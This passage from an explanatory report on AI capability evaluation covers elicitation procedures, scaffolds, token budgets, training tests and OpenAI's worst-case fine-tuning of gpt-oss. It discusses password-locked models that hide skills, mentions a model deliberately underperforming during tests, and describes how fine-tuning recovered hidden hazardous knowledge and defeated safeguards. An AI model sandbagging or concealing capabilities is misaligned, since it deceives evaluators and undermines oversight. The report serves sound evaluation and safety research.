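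Epoch AI also used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted combinations of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation between models. One component, with positive weights on the benchmarks that dominated it, accounted for about half. This is the general factor: a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the rest. The next component was only borderline significant. It favoured models that were good at tasks with many steps of tool use and worse at vision and advanced maths, and the five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI connects this with Anthropic's focus on coding. (Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar entries, which may make the pattern look neater than it is.)

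The general factor has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on many kinds of tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. In the deep world, a low score in an unprepared domain would be fairly strong evidence that the domain is hard for AI. In the contingent world, it would be almost no evidence of that, because nobody would expect improvement without dedicated work.

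Epoch AI treats Claude's weakness in maths as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence. Neither is conclusive, since developers might buy specialised environments and still get good spillover from them. Epoch AI's later *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's lead in software engineering has persisted, but that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point of their general level in maths. Either more maths training or spillover could have closed the gap.

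In the train-before-test study by Zhang and colleagues, one component accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before equal preparation and 86% after it. Within the Qwen family, the share rose from 74% to 93%. Much of what looked like a special talent for one benchmark was probably unequal practice. But every model had received training for every benchmark, so the result shows that models which learn one task well tend to learn others well. It does not show spillover, in which training on one task improves performance on another.

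A direct test would check whether scores on a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer had trained for followed general capability. Epoch AI suggests this test but notes that outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which skills are unusual. It also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when leading models do badly on them, so a sample of well-known hard benchmarks would probably make spillover look weaker than it is.

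An outsider can at least compare a model's score in a domain with the scores of equally capable models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one general scale, and Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark. There are also indices for single domains. In an example from Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with 160 in maths and 155 in general is as good at maths as expected for a model with a general value of 160. If a model scores well below expectation in one domain, its developer may have neglected that domain.

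This comparison can't detect a domain that every developer has neglected, because the expected score comes from other models' results and will also be low if all of them lack preparation. In that case, it is more useful to look at several model generations and at similar domains that no developer has targeted. If scores rose with general capability in those domains but stayed flat in the one under study, the failure is better evidence of a real difficulty. Even then, general training may have missed one component that would be easy to supply, as it had with the format of the clinical benchmark.

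### Old models in published studies

Published scores often come from models that were already behind when researchers tested them. *Frontier Lag* used a language model to sort 112,303 records of papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026, and kept 18,574 that evaluated language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. In the median paper, the model tested was 10.45 ECI points below the best one publicly available at the time, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between tested models and the best available ones has been growing by about four points a year.

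The size of the lag is less certain than its existence. Most papers don't give test dates, so the auditors estimated many of them. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI value, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may have inflated the larger figure, or researchers who report dates may also be more careful to test recent models.

Information about elicitation is even scarcer. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, about 21% disclosed in the full text whether it was on. Readers of the other 79% can't tell whether a low score came from the model at its best or with a major feature switched off. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts framed their conclusions as about AI in general rather than the models tested.

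The audit covers both high and low scores, and the auditors did not rerun any tests. They looked for an asymmetry between favourable and unfavourable findings but found no clear evidence of one. Their figures therefore show how often published scores come from outdated or poorly documented set-ups, but not how many low scores would rise with a newer model or better elicitation.

Anyone using the checklist on a published score should first find the exact model and the test date. A paper from 2026 may have tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and training environments that developers bought in 2026 had no effect on that model.

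## Removing failures caused by prompts, tools and too few attempts

An evaluator who knows which model produced a low score, and how little preparation it had, can start with the easiest fixes. Many failures come from a garbled prompt, a missing tool or a tight limit on attempts, and a few days of elicitation can remove them. The failures that remain are better evidence of a missing skill, as long as the evaluator looked hard for fixes and did not simply tune the set-up to the test questions.

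### METR's procedure

METR's 2024 guidelines set out this search step by step. The evaluator starts with a model that has had at least basic fine-tuning to follow instructions and use tools, inside a scaffold that lets it reason in writing, run commands and keep track of long tasks. The evaluator experiments on a development set of tasks and leaves a separate test set untouched until the end, because adjusting a prompt until the score rises partly fits the prompt to the tasks used.

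The evaluator runs the agent on the development set, reads the failed attempts and sorts them by cause. METR has a different rule for each of three kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | Example | What to do on the development set | What to do on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: unrelated to the skill, and one small fix works for nearly all tasks | A bug in the agent program cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun the task, repair the attempt and let it continue, or count it as a success |
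| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it with training or better tools | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off: easy to fix for one task, but the fix may do harm elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Look for a fix that works across tasks | Leave it as a failure, unless the evaluator decided earlier to treat this kind as spurious |

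Trade-offs need their own rule. Telling the over-careful model to hurry, for example, would fix its failure on this task but might make it skip necessary checks on another.

To tell whether a failure is spurious or real, METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the domain could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the model keeps erring in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, a sentence in the prompt may fix the problem. If it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how much of its budget a plan will use, no single sentence will help, and METR would call the failure real. Refusals count as spurious, including mistaken ones, such as when a model says it can't use the internet even though it has a browser. Evaluators learn more by removing the cause of a refusal and rerunning the task, because they then have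 an attempt to judge. Harding and Sharadin would instead discard refusals before judging a model's ability.

The evaluator stops working on the development set after dealing with every spurious failure and all the other major causes, or after addressing the five most important causes if new kinds of failure keep turning up. The evaluator then runs the test set and applies the rules in the last column. Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate the model's ability, since a model that refused a task might otherwise have failed it for another reason. That may suit a safety test, where an underestimate is the worse mistake, but rerunning the task gives a fairer estimate.

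In the final report, the evaluator explains every test attempt that fell short of the best possible score and states that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. They also list any warning signs. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests overfitting, and frequent failures on easy tasks suggest that something is still wrong with the elicitation. If the repairs and reruns lowered the total score, somebody may have been gaming the test. Where possible, METR also recommends asking another team to try to beat the result and running the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to act less capable than it is unless it is given a password. A good procedure should bring out the hidden ability without the password.

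METR warned that it had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or that they respond to repair as described. It later sorted 152 failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o into these kinds, classifying 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as trade-offs. By that count, just over half of the failures were poor evidence of inability. But calling a failure spurious is a prediction that a small repair will work, and that prediction needs to be tested.

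AISI's protocol focuses more on how to design elicitation experiments. Its researchers set a baseline score, choose the type of analysis, run a small pilot and guard against test material leaking into the data they use to improve the agent. They record the techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. These records would also help prevent people from remembering only the successes. AISI admits that prompt writing and scaffold design are partly a craft, and treats its advice on them as provisional.

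AISI also adjusts its elicitation effort to the malicious users it is worried about, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. A scaffold with several cooperating copies of a model may be realistic for one group and out of reach for another. NAAIMES (2026), an international network concerned with AI evaluation, has since covered elicitation experiments in a best-practice document for outside evaluators.

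### The gains on GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an experiment on how much this kind of work can raise scores. It assembled 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions with a web browser, and did not use them in its own development work. An agent built on the base version of GPT-4, before OpenAI's further training, succeeded on 5% of them. The June 2023 release of GPT-4, with the same simple scaffold, succeeded on 30%.

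To improve the agent further, METR rewrote the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but this last increase was not statistically significant.

OpenAI's training therefore made a very large difference, about as large as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so its 5% score probably understates what it could do. METR's own additions achieved much less, despite considerable effort. METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to dramatically improve a model already trained competently to act as an agent. The evidence is weak, since each score had a margin of about 6 points either way, and a real gain of 8 points or more would fit the data well. METR also had not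 tried many obvious techniques, could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

A bigger limitation is that the tasks did not focus on dangerous skills. METR pointed out that such skills may be less similar to anything OpenAI had already optimised, leaving more easy gains. For the same reason, a small gain from extra prompting on programming and general questions is a poor guide to the gain available in any domain that developers haven't targeted.

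In the same experiment, METR also ran the same model in two publicly available agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own simplest agent. A low score from a popular downloaded program may therefore reflect the program's faults.

### Scaffolds since GPT-4

Later work has found scaffold effects of widely varying size. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) estimated the length of software task that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete. The developers' own coding products, Claude Code and Codex, did not seem to outperform METR's default scaffolds. One scaffold in the comparison was a plain loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 gained almost ten points on SWE-bench Pro when it moved from a standardised harness to Claude Code, so the benefit depends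 on the tasks and on the scaffold used for comparison. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and concluded that in some cases asking which scaffold is running makes nearly as much sense as asking which model is.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize published on the same day, are the most extreme recent case: 62.7% in the standard program and 99.9% in the one that preserves its reasoning. The model was the same, so the scaffold accounts for nearly all of the difference. (The two best scores came from different settings for reasoning effort, but at the highest setting the gap was still 62.7% to 98.6%.)

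More reasoning only partly made up for the weaker scaffold. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 35.2% in the standard scaffold and 96.7% in the other. Even at maximum effort, it scored far below 96.7% in the standard scaffold. With reasoning off, there should be no private reasoning to preserve, so the handling of the conversation history presumably explains the gap between those two scores. The best run in the better scaffold also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best run in the standard one.

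Under METR's rules, a loss of memory between moves would be a spurious failure, since it has nothing to do with puzzles and one repair helps on every game. ARC Prize has a reasonable argument for counting part of it as a real failure. Its standard program lets a model carry forward any notes it chooses to write, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with only those notes. Poor notes are a real failure if the test is whether a model can decide for itself what to remember, but they are an obstacle to remove before concluding that it can't work out unfamiliar games.

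Removing the obstacle did not help every model equally. When OpenAI made much the same repairs for GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still well below Astra's. The comparison is rough, because ARC Prize's headline scores for Astra come from a different, semi-private set of games. Even so, the older model's remaining shortfall is much more likely to reflect a real limitation than its original score was.

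### Repeated attempts

A model's output is partly random, so it may fail a task once and solve it the next time. Evaluators use pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, to measure the benefit of trying again. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives an example from CyberGym, a benchmark based on real open-source software. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received some targeted cyber training, found previously unknown vulnerabilities in 5% of the software projects with one trial at each, and in over 33% with thirty.

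If every project had offered the same 5% chance, and the trials were independent, thirty trials should have done far better:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^30 = 1 − 0.21 = 0.79

The real figure is less than half of that 79% because some projects are much harder than others. Suppose the model has a 15% chance per trial on one-third of the projects and no chance on the rest. Its average on a single trial is still 5%. After thirty trials, it will almost certainly have solved each project in the easier third and none of the others, which gives a pass@30 of about 33%. Extra trials help most on projects where success is possible but unlikely, and don't help on projects the model always or never solves, including any that contain no undiscovered vulnerability.

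A different mixture would produce nearly the same two figures. If the model always succeeded on 4% of projects and had a 1.2% chance of success per trial on all the others, it would score about 5% on one trial and 33% on thirty. Thirty more trials would raise the score to about 53%, but would add almost nothing in the first mixture. To judge whether more trials are worthwhile, an evaluator therefore needs the success rate on each task, or at least the score at several values of k.

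Anthropic also tested whether Sonnet 4.5 could reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description. It succeeded on 28.9% with a limit of $2 per vulnerability, and on 66.7% with thirty trials and no such limit, at about $45 per task. Because the spending limit and the number of trials changed together, the extra trials may not explain the whole improvement. Anthropic argues that the second figure is more realistic for a determined attacker, who can keep trying after many failures. The first figure is more relevant to someone who needs a correct result on the first attempt.

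Giving a weaker model more attempts does not always raise its score to that of a stronger one. On Cybench, a set of tasks from security competitions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt per task than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 did with ten.

A high pass@k is also useful only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt. Ten random guesses at a four-option multiple-choice question will include the right answer 94% of the time, even if the guesser knows nothing about the subject. When a model looks for vulnerabilities, a tester can recognise a successful attempt by checking whether the reported vulnerability exists.

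McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this recognition matters. They let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI submit answers repeatedly within a single run, either with feedback on whether each answer was right or with only confirmation that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro the difference was smaller, 16.0 points against 12.7, perhaps because a model can find errors by running code.

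Even the figure of 9.3 points slightly overstates the models' performance, because the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, although a user wouldn't know which one to choose. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

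### Token budgets

A limit on the length of a run can have the same effect as a limit on attempts. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and evaluators usually stop an agent once it has used a set number of them. Until recently this limit hardly mattered, because an agent that had not succeeded early tended to repeat itself without making progress.

Larger token budgets now help models in tests of security skills. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work with Irregular, an AI security company, in which models from November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. This did not require an elaborate agent, though AISI did add a tool that summarised earlier work when the conversation grew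 too long. Older models in the same type of scaffold gained less, which suggests that the ability to use a long run depends at least partly on the model.

The runs were cheap enough that cost is a poor reason to use a small budget on an important question. At the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500. But each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the one before.

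To decide when to stop a run, Irregular calculates the cost per success, which is the total spending on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It starts high, because very short runs rarely succeed, then falls as the token budget grows. Eventually it rises again, when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants value for money, but an evaluator looking for the limit of what a model can do would have to set a larger one.

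A larger token budget can greatly change how capable a model appears. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task, in skilled human time, that the best current models complete 80% of the time. The estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because it probably exceeds the length of any task in the test. AISI gave 12 hours as the longest task in its cyber suite in May 2026. We can be much more confident that a larger budget raises the estimate, because longer tasks need more tokens and a fixed limit cuts them off first. On The Last Ones, a simulated network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

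Outside cyber security the results are mixed. McFadyen and colleagues gave the same simple scaffold to every model on five other benchmarks and compared the usual published budget with a much larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
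| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

(The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, so it amounts to between one and two more problems solved, and the gain varied widely between models.)

The two smallest gains, on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, have different explanations. The usual token budget for SWE-Bench Pro is already large enough to capture nearly everything this scaffold can gain from a longer run. The usual budget for HealthBench is tiny, yet 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can test its own work, as it can with code, and help little where feedback is weak or missing. If that is right, many untargeted domains will resemble HealthBench, because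 domains without automatic checks are also hard for developers to train for. In those domains, a bigger budget would be a poor way to find out whether the skill is within the model's reach.

The shape of the curve near the limit helps to interpret a low score. McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast the score is still rising there:

rate = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

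The rate is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40% at half the token limit and 43% at the limit, the rate is 3 ÷ log₁₀ 2, or about 10 points. The curve is called flat when the rate is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, so each score is a lower bound. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score levelled off at a low level. More tokens would probably not have raised it, so it is better evidence of a real limitation. As McFadyen and colleagues stress, however, it is still evidence about one scaffold. Scores can also level off because a scaffold handles long conversations badly, and the standard scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 shows how much that can matter.

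### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten extra points on a cyber test are not the same amount of progress, which makes it hard to compare the benefits of different repairs. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an improvement made after training. The calculation has four steps:

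1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure its performance with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the second level without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Step 3 is usually the hardest, because no one will train a new model just for this comparison. Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for published cases in which a small model with an improvement beat a larger one without it. For example, OpenAI researchers had a 6-billion-parameter model write 100 solutions to each maths problem and trained a second model to pick the best. The pair beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that took about 26 times as much compute to train. The gain was therefore more than 26, although the system also used about 200 times as much compute per problem as the small model would use to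 write one solution.

Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, so fine-tuning at 0.1% of that cost would come to $50,000, not counting people's time. A small team could afford that, which makes a weak result from an unmodified model poor evidence of what other people could do with it.

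Training compute grows over time, so a gain can also be expressed in years. If compute for leading models rises fivefold a year, the time needed for a tenfold increase is:

log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years

A tenfold gain from better elicitation then equals about 1.4 years of growth in training compute. METR's GPT-4 experiment suggests that a gain of this size is realistic. OpenAI's later training improved the score about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used roughly ten times the compute of GPT-3.5. This conversion is crude because the compute figures are outsiders' guesses and the two models differed in other ways. The 1.4-year figure also includes only growth in compute, and training methods improve too, so new models might close the same gap sooner.

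A gain measured on one benchmark can't be assumed to apply to another. Fine-tuning a Google model on carefully cleaned scientific papers produced a gain of more than 67 on two hard sets of maths and science problems, but only about 5 on two easier tests. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on that skill and none on many other language tasks. Extra pre-training compute tends to help almost everywhere, so a gain of 10 in one domain improves a model much less overall than training it with ten times the compute.

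Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. One method, which extends a trend line beyond the available models, gave a gain of 1.2 million for two techniques combined on a maths benchmark. They called some of these estimates implausibly high. The typical values are more believable than the extremes, but they come from models now several generations old.

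Running a model for longer can also make up for less training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute when it runs to perform equally well. But in every period MIRI examined, performance stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training did better at any token budget.

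Nobody has established how these gains combine. If a better scaffold and a longer run each give a tenfold gain, using both could give a hundredfold gain, or barely more than tenfold if they fix the same failures. Eli and Joel, who extended the analysis for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, concluded that there was too little data to forecast the gains over time. They recommended testing how the techniques combine and measuring the gains directly on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities, instead of averaging over ordinary tasks.

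## Training a model on the domain to see whether the score moves

Better prompts, better tools and longer runs don't change the model itself. If its score stays low after an evaluator tries them, the next step is to train the model on the domain and test it again. Training takes more resources than rewriting a prompt, but it can show whether the model could learn a skill it doesn't yet have.

### How a training test works

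The evaluator collects tasks from the domain and sets some aside as a test set. The evaluator also holds back a few to help decide when to stop training, since a model trained for too long can start to memorise its training tasks. The evaluator then trains a copy of the model on the rest and runs both the original and the copy on the test set, with the same tools and number of attempts.

The two main ways to train the copy are fine-tuning on demonstrations and RL. Fine-tuning makes answers like the demonstrations more likely, but it requires a person or another model that can already do the task well. RL requires only a way to grade the model's attempts, but it has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds.

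The starting success rate matters a great deal in RL. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour, and Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, set out the best result that training can reach under such a penalty. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, it comes to:

odds of success after = odds of success before × exp(1 ÷ β)

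If β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts could then reach a success rate of about 96%, which would look as if it had suddenly gained a new skill. A model that succeeds once in a billion attempts would still succeed only about 0.002% of the time. These figures also assume that the successes turn up during training. In 10,000 attempts, the first model would succeed about ten times, and the second would almost certainly not succeed at all.

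A model's score can rise after training for reasons other than a new skill. The original model may have refused some tasks, or the training may have taught it the format of the questions, as happened with MMLU. An evaluator can separate these effects by training more copies of the model, for example one trained only to stop refusing. That copy's improvement over the original comes from no longer refusing, and any further improvement in the copy trained on the domain comes from the domain training.

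### Drawing out a skill and teaching a new one

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between eliciting a skill the model had already learned and teaching one it lacked. Two models can start with the same low score and improve by the same amount, even if training elicited the skill in one and taught it to the other.

They propose to tell the cases apart by measuring how much information the model absorbs during training. At each training example, they record how badly the model predicted the right answer before learning from it. This error is measured in bits, and it is 1 bit when the model gives the right answer a probability of 50%. The excess description length (EDL) is then:

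EDL = total error over the first pass through n examples − n × average error on new examples after training

Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start with an error of 1 bit per question and finish at 0.1. The first reaches 0.1 after ten questions, so its EDL is 109 − 100 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily over the whole set, so its EDL is about 550 − 100 = 450 bits. The first model probably had the skill already, while the second had to learn much more from the data. Real training is messier, partly because a model can learn the answer format very quickly, which also lowers the error early on.

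*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, a tiny fraction of a model's total, could close up to half of a performance gap. Changing so few parameters leaves little room to store new knowledge, so this result also supports the idea that bringing out a latent skill takes very little training.

But many skills fall somewhere between latent and missing. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a model learning the identifier codes that a medical database assigns to symptoms and other traits. The model learned a code sooner if it already had some weak association between the term and the code. Li and Liu therefore define elicitation by what a model can produce in practice, with a finite number of attempts and a finite amount of search. Training creates a capability only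 if it extends what the model can reach within those limits. The boundary then depends on where the limits are set, so one evaluator could call a result teaching while another, who allows more attempts, calls it elicitation.

Whether training elicits a skill or teaches it matters less to anyone assessing what outsiders could do with a model, if those outsiders could pay for either kind of training, because the harm is the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that malicious actors can fine-tune an open-weight model to perform better at harmful tasks. The distinction still helps to estimate how much data and computing power they would need. A latent skill may need only a little, while Donoway and colleagues expect a missing one to need more.

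### Skills hidden on purpose

The password-locked models that METR recommends for checking an elicitation procedure can also show how well a training test works. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made models imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained the password. They then tried to recover the hidden skills through further training. The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

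In most cases, very few demonstrations were enough to recover the hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer conveys less and is easier to memorise. Demonstrations from one area of maths also restored performance in the others, often even when each area had its own password.

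Restoration failed, or was only partial, in several situations:

- The demonstrations were poor. When they came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model ended up better than its teacher but often far below its own hidden level, and adding more of them didn't help.
- The model could not imitate the demonstrations well. On explaining faulty code, it never reached the level it showed with the password, even with good reference answers.
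- RL started from too low a level. It usually worked when the locked model succeeded now and then, but it did much worse on maths because the imitated model was very bad at maths. It achieved nothing when the locked model produced random text.

In a neglected domain, evaluators may find nobody who can provide good demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues raise the problem of poor demonstrations when discussing an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. They think such an evaluation supports a weaker conclusion about what the newer model can't do.

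Password-locking may also make recovery look easier than it usually is, because the researchers had trained the models to do the tasks well with the password. When they trained tiny models to be locked from the start, instead of locking them afterwards, recovery took two to four times as much data. A model might also underperform deliberately during a test, which would be harder to detect and undo than a simple password lock.

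In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with models they had made harder to unlock through circuit-breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen material. Combinations of methods still recovered the hidden skill fairly well on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of potentially hazardous knowledge. On open-ended coding problems, they found that only fine-tuning and training against refusals worked, so an evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that those models couldn't code.

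### Knowledge left out from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case, in which the model really does lack the knowledge. They removed text related to dangerous uses of biology from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, in effect creating an untargeted domain on purpose. An automatic filter removed documents containing at least two listed keywords. In one version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

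The filtered models were tested on WMDP's biology questions, which cover harmless knowledge related to the dangerous kind. When the models judged each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 24,000 relevant scientific documents, for 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens in total. The filtered models substantially resisted this. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

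Another experiment distinguished hidden knowledge from missing knowledge by fine-tuning models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to the test. Models protected by circuit-breaking rapidly recovered their biology scores. They could not have learned the biology from that text, so the knowledge must still have been there. The filtered models did not improve. This kind of fine-tuning takes little compute, and evaluators could use it in other domains to check whether a low score comes from a fragile block on the skill.

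Fine-tuning did not overcome the filtered models' inability, but the effort was modest. Each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the training data to be a bigger obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and data about real weapons might be much harder to obtain. But they did not measure how much difference better data would make.

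The filtered models did well on an "open-book" version of the test, in which the prompt contained a passage with the answer. They could still apply facts they hadn't learned, so a search tool might make up for much of what the filter removed, though a person with the same tool could also find the facts without the model. When the researchers combined fine-tuning with open-book questions, every defence they tried failed.

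O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering out training text suppresses precise facts found in few documents, but not general tendencies such as writing abusive text, which require no special knowledge. Their models were small and not competitive with others of their size. The study therefore shows that a gap in factual knowledge can persist through a stated amount of training, but it provides little evidence about how hard it would be to restore other kinds of skill.

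### When small models fail to learn

A model can have all the relevant facts and still lack a way of working. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on a model whose first stage of training included only error-free solutions to maths problems, with no examples of anyone noticing and correcting a mistake. The researchers then tried to teach it this skill with a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and makes only limited changes to the model, but this failed. Fine-tuning the whole model also failed unless it went on for about as long as the original training. For a leading model, that would cost far more than a small team could afford.

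RL has worked better on skills just beyond what a model can already do. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes experiments with artificial reasoning problems that get harder as the number of operations increases. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, which the model had already learned to solve, RL made it more likely to succeed on the first attempt but did not improve pass@128. Training with RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on harder problems, so the model was solving some that it had previously failed to solve in 128 attempts.

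The most useful guide to these mixed results comes from Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*. Qu recommends measuring two things before training: whether the model ever solves the whole task in a large number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each component step when somebody sets that step up for it. The combination suggests what kind of training to try:

| Whole task | Component steps | Likely problem | Training to try |
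|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes solved | Reliable | The model succeeds too rarely | RL |
| Almost never solved | Reliable | The model can't combine the steps | Demonstrations of whole solutions, easier versions or rewards for partial progress, then RL |
| Almost never solved | Unreliable | The model lacks some of the steps | More training data or demonstrations for those steps |
| Often solved | Unreliable | The tests of the steps are faulty, or the model uses a shortcut | None until somebody has checked the tests |

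Qu tested part of this on three small language models with artificial tasks. Some models could carry out every step reliably but did not improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of training on whole solutions, RL improved them substantially. An evaluator who stopped after the first RL run would have seen what looked like a real inability.

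In theory, even a large amount of RL can fail without showing that no method could teach the model the skill. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only the final answer earns a reward, improving significantly on the original model may take exponentially many graded attempts in the worst case. This doesn't predict how many attempts an ordinary domain would take.

A model's score just before RL can also be a poor guide to how well it will do afterward. Qu cites work by Kang and colleagues in which models that scored higher after fine-tuning sometimes ended up weaker than lower-scoring ones after identical RL. An evaluator choosing which version of a model to train shouldn't assume that the one with the highest score now will be the best after RL.

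These experiments used small models and mostly artificial tasks, so they are more useful for explaining why training fails than for predicting how often it will fail in a real domain. The quick gains that Wang and Heckel obtained on a clinical benchmark fit the first row of the table, since their models had probably already learned much of the medicine.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

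The most thorough published test of this kind on a large model is OpenAI's, from August 2025. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, the company wanted to know how dangerous a determined outsider could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and cyber security. They imagined an adversary who had strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and who could collect training data but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which most outsiders would not have.

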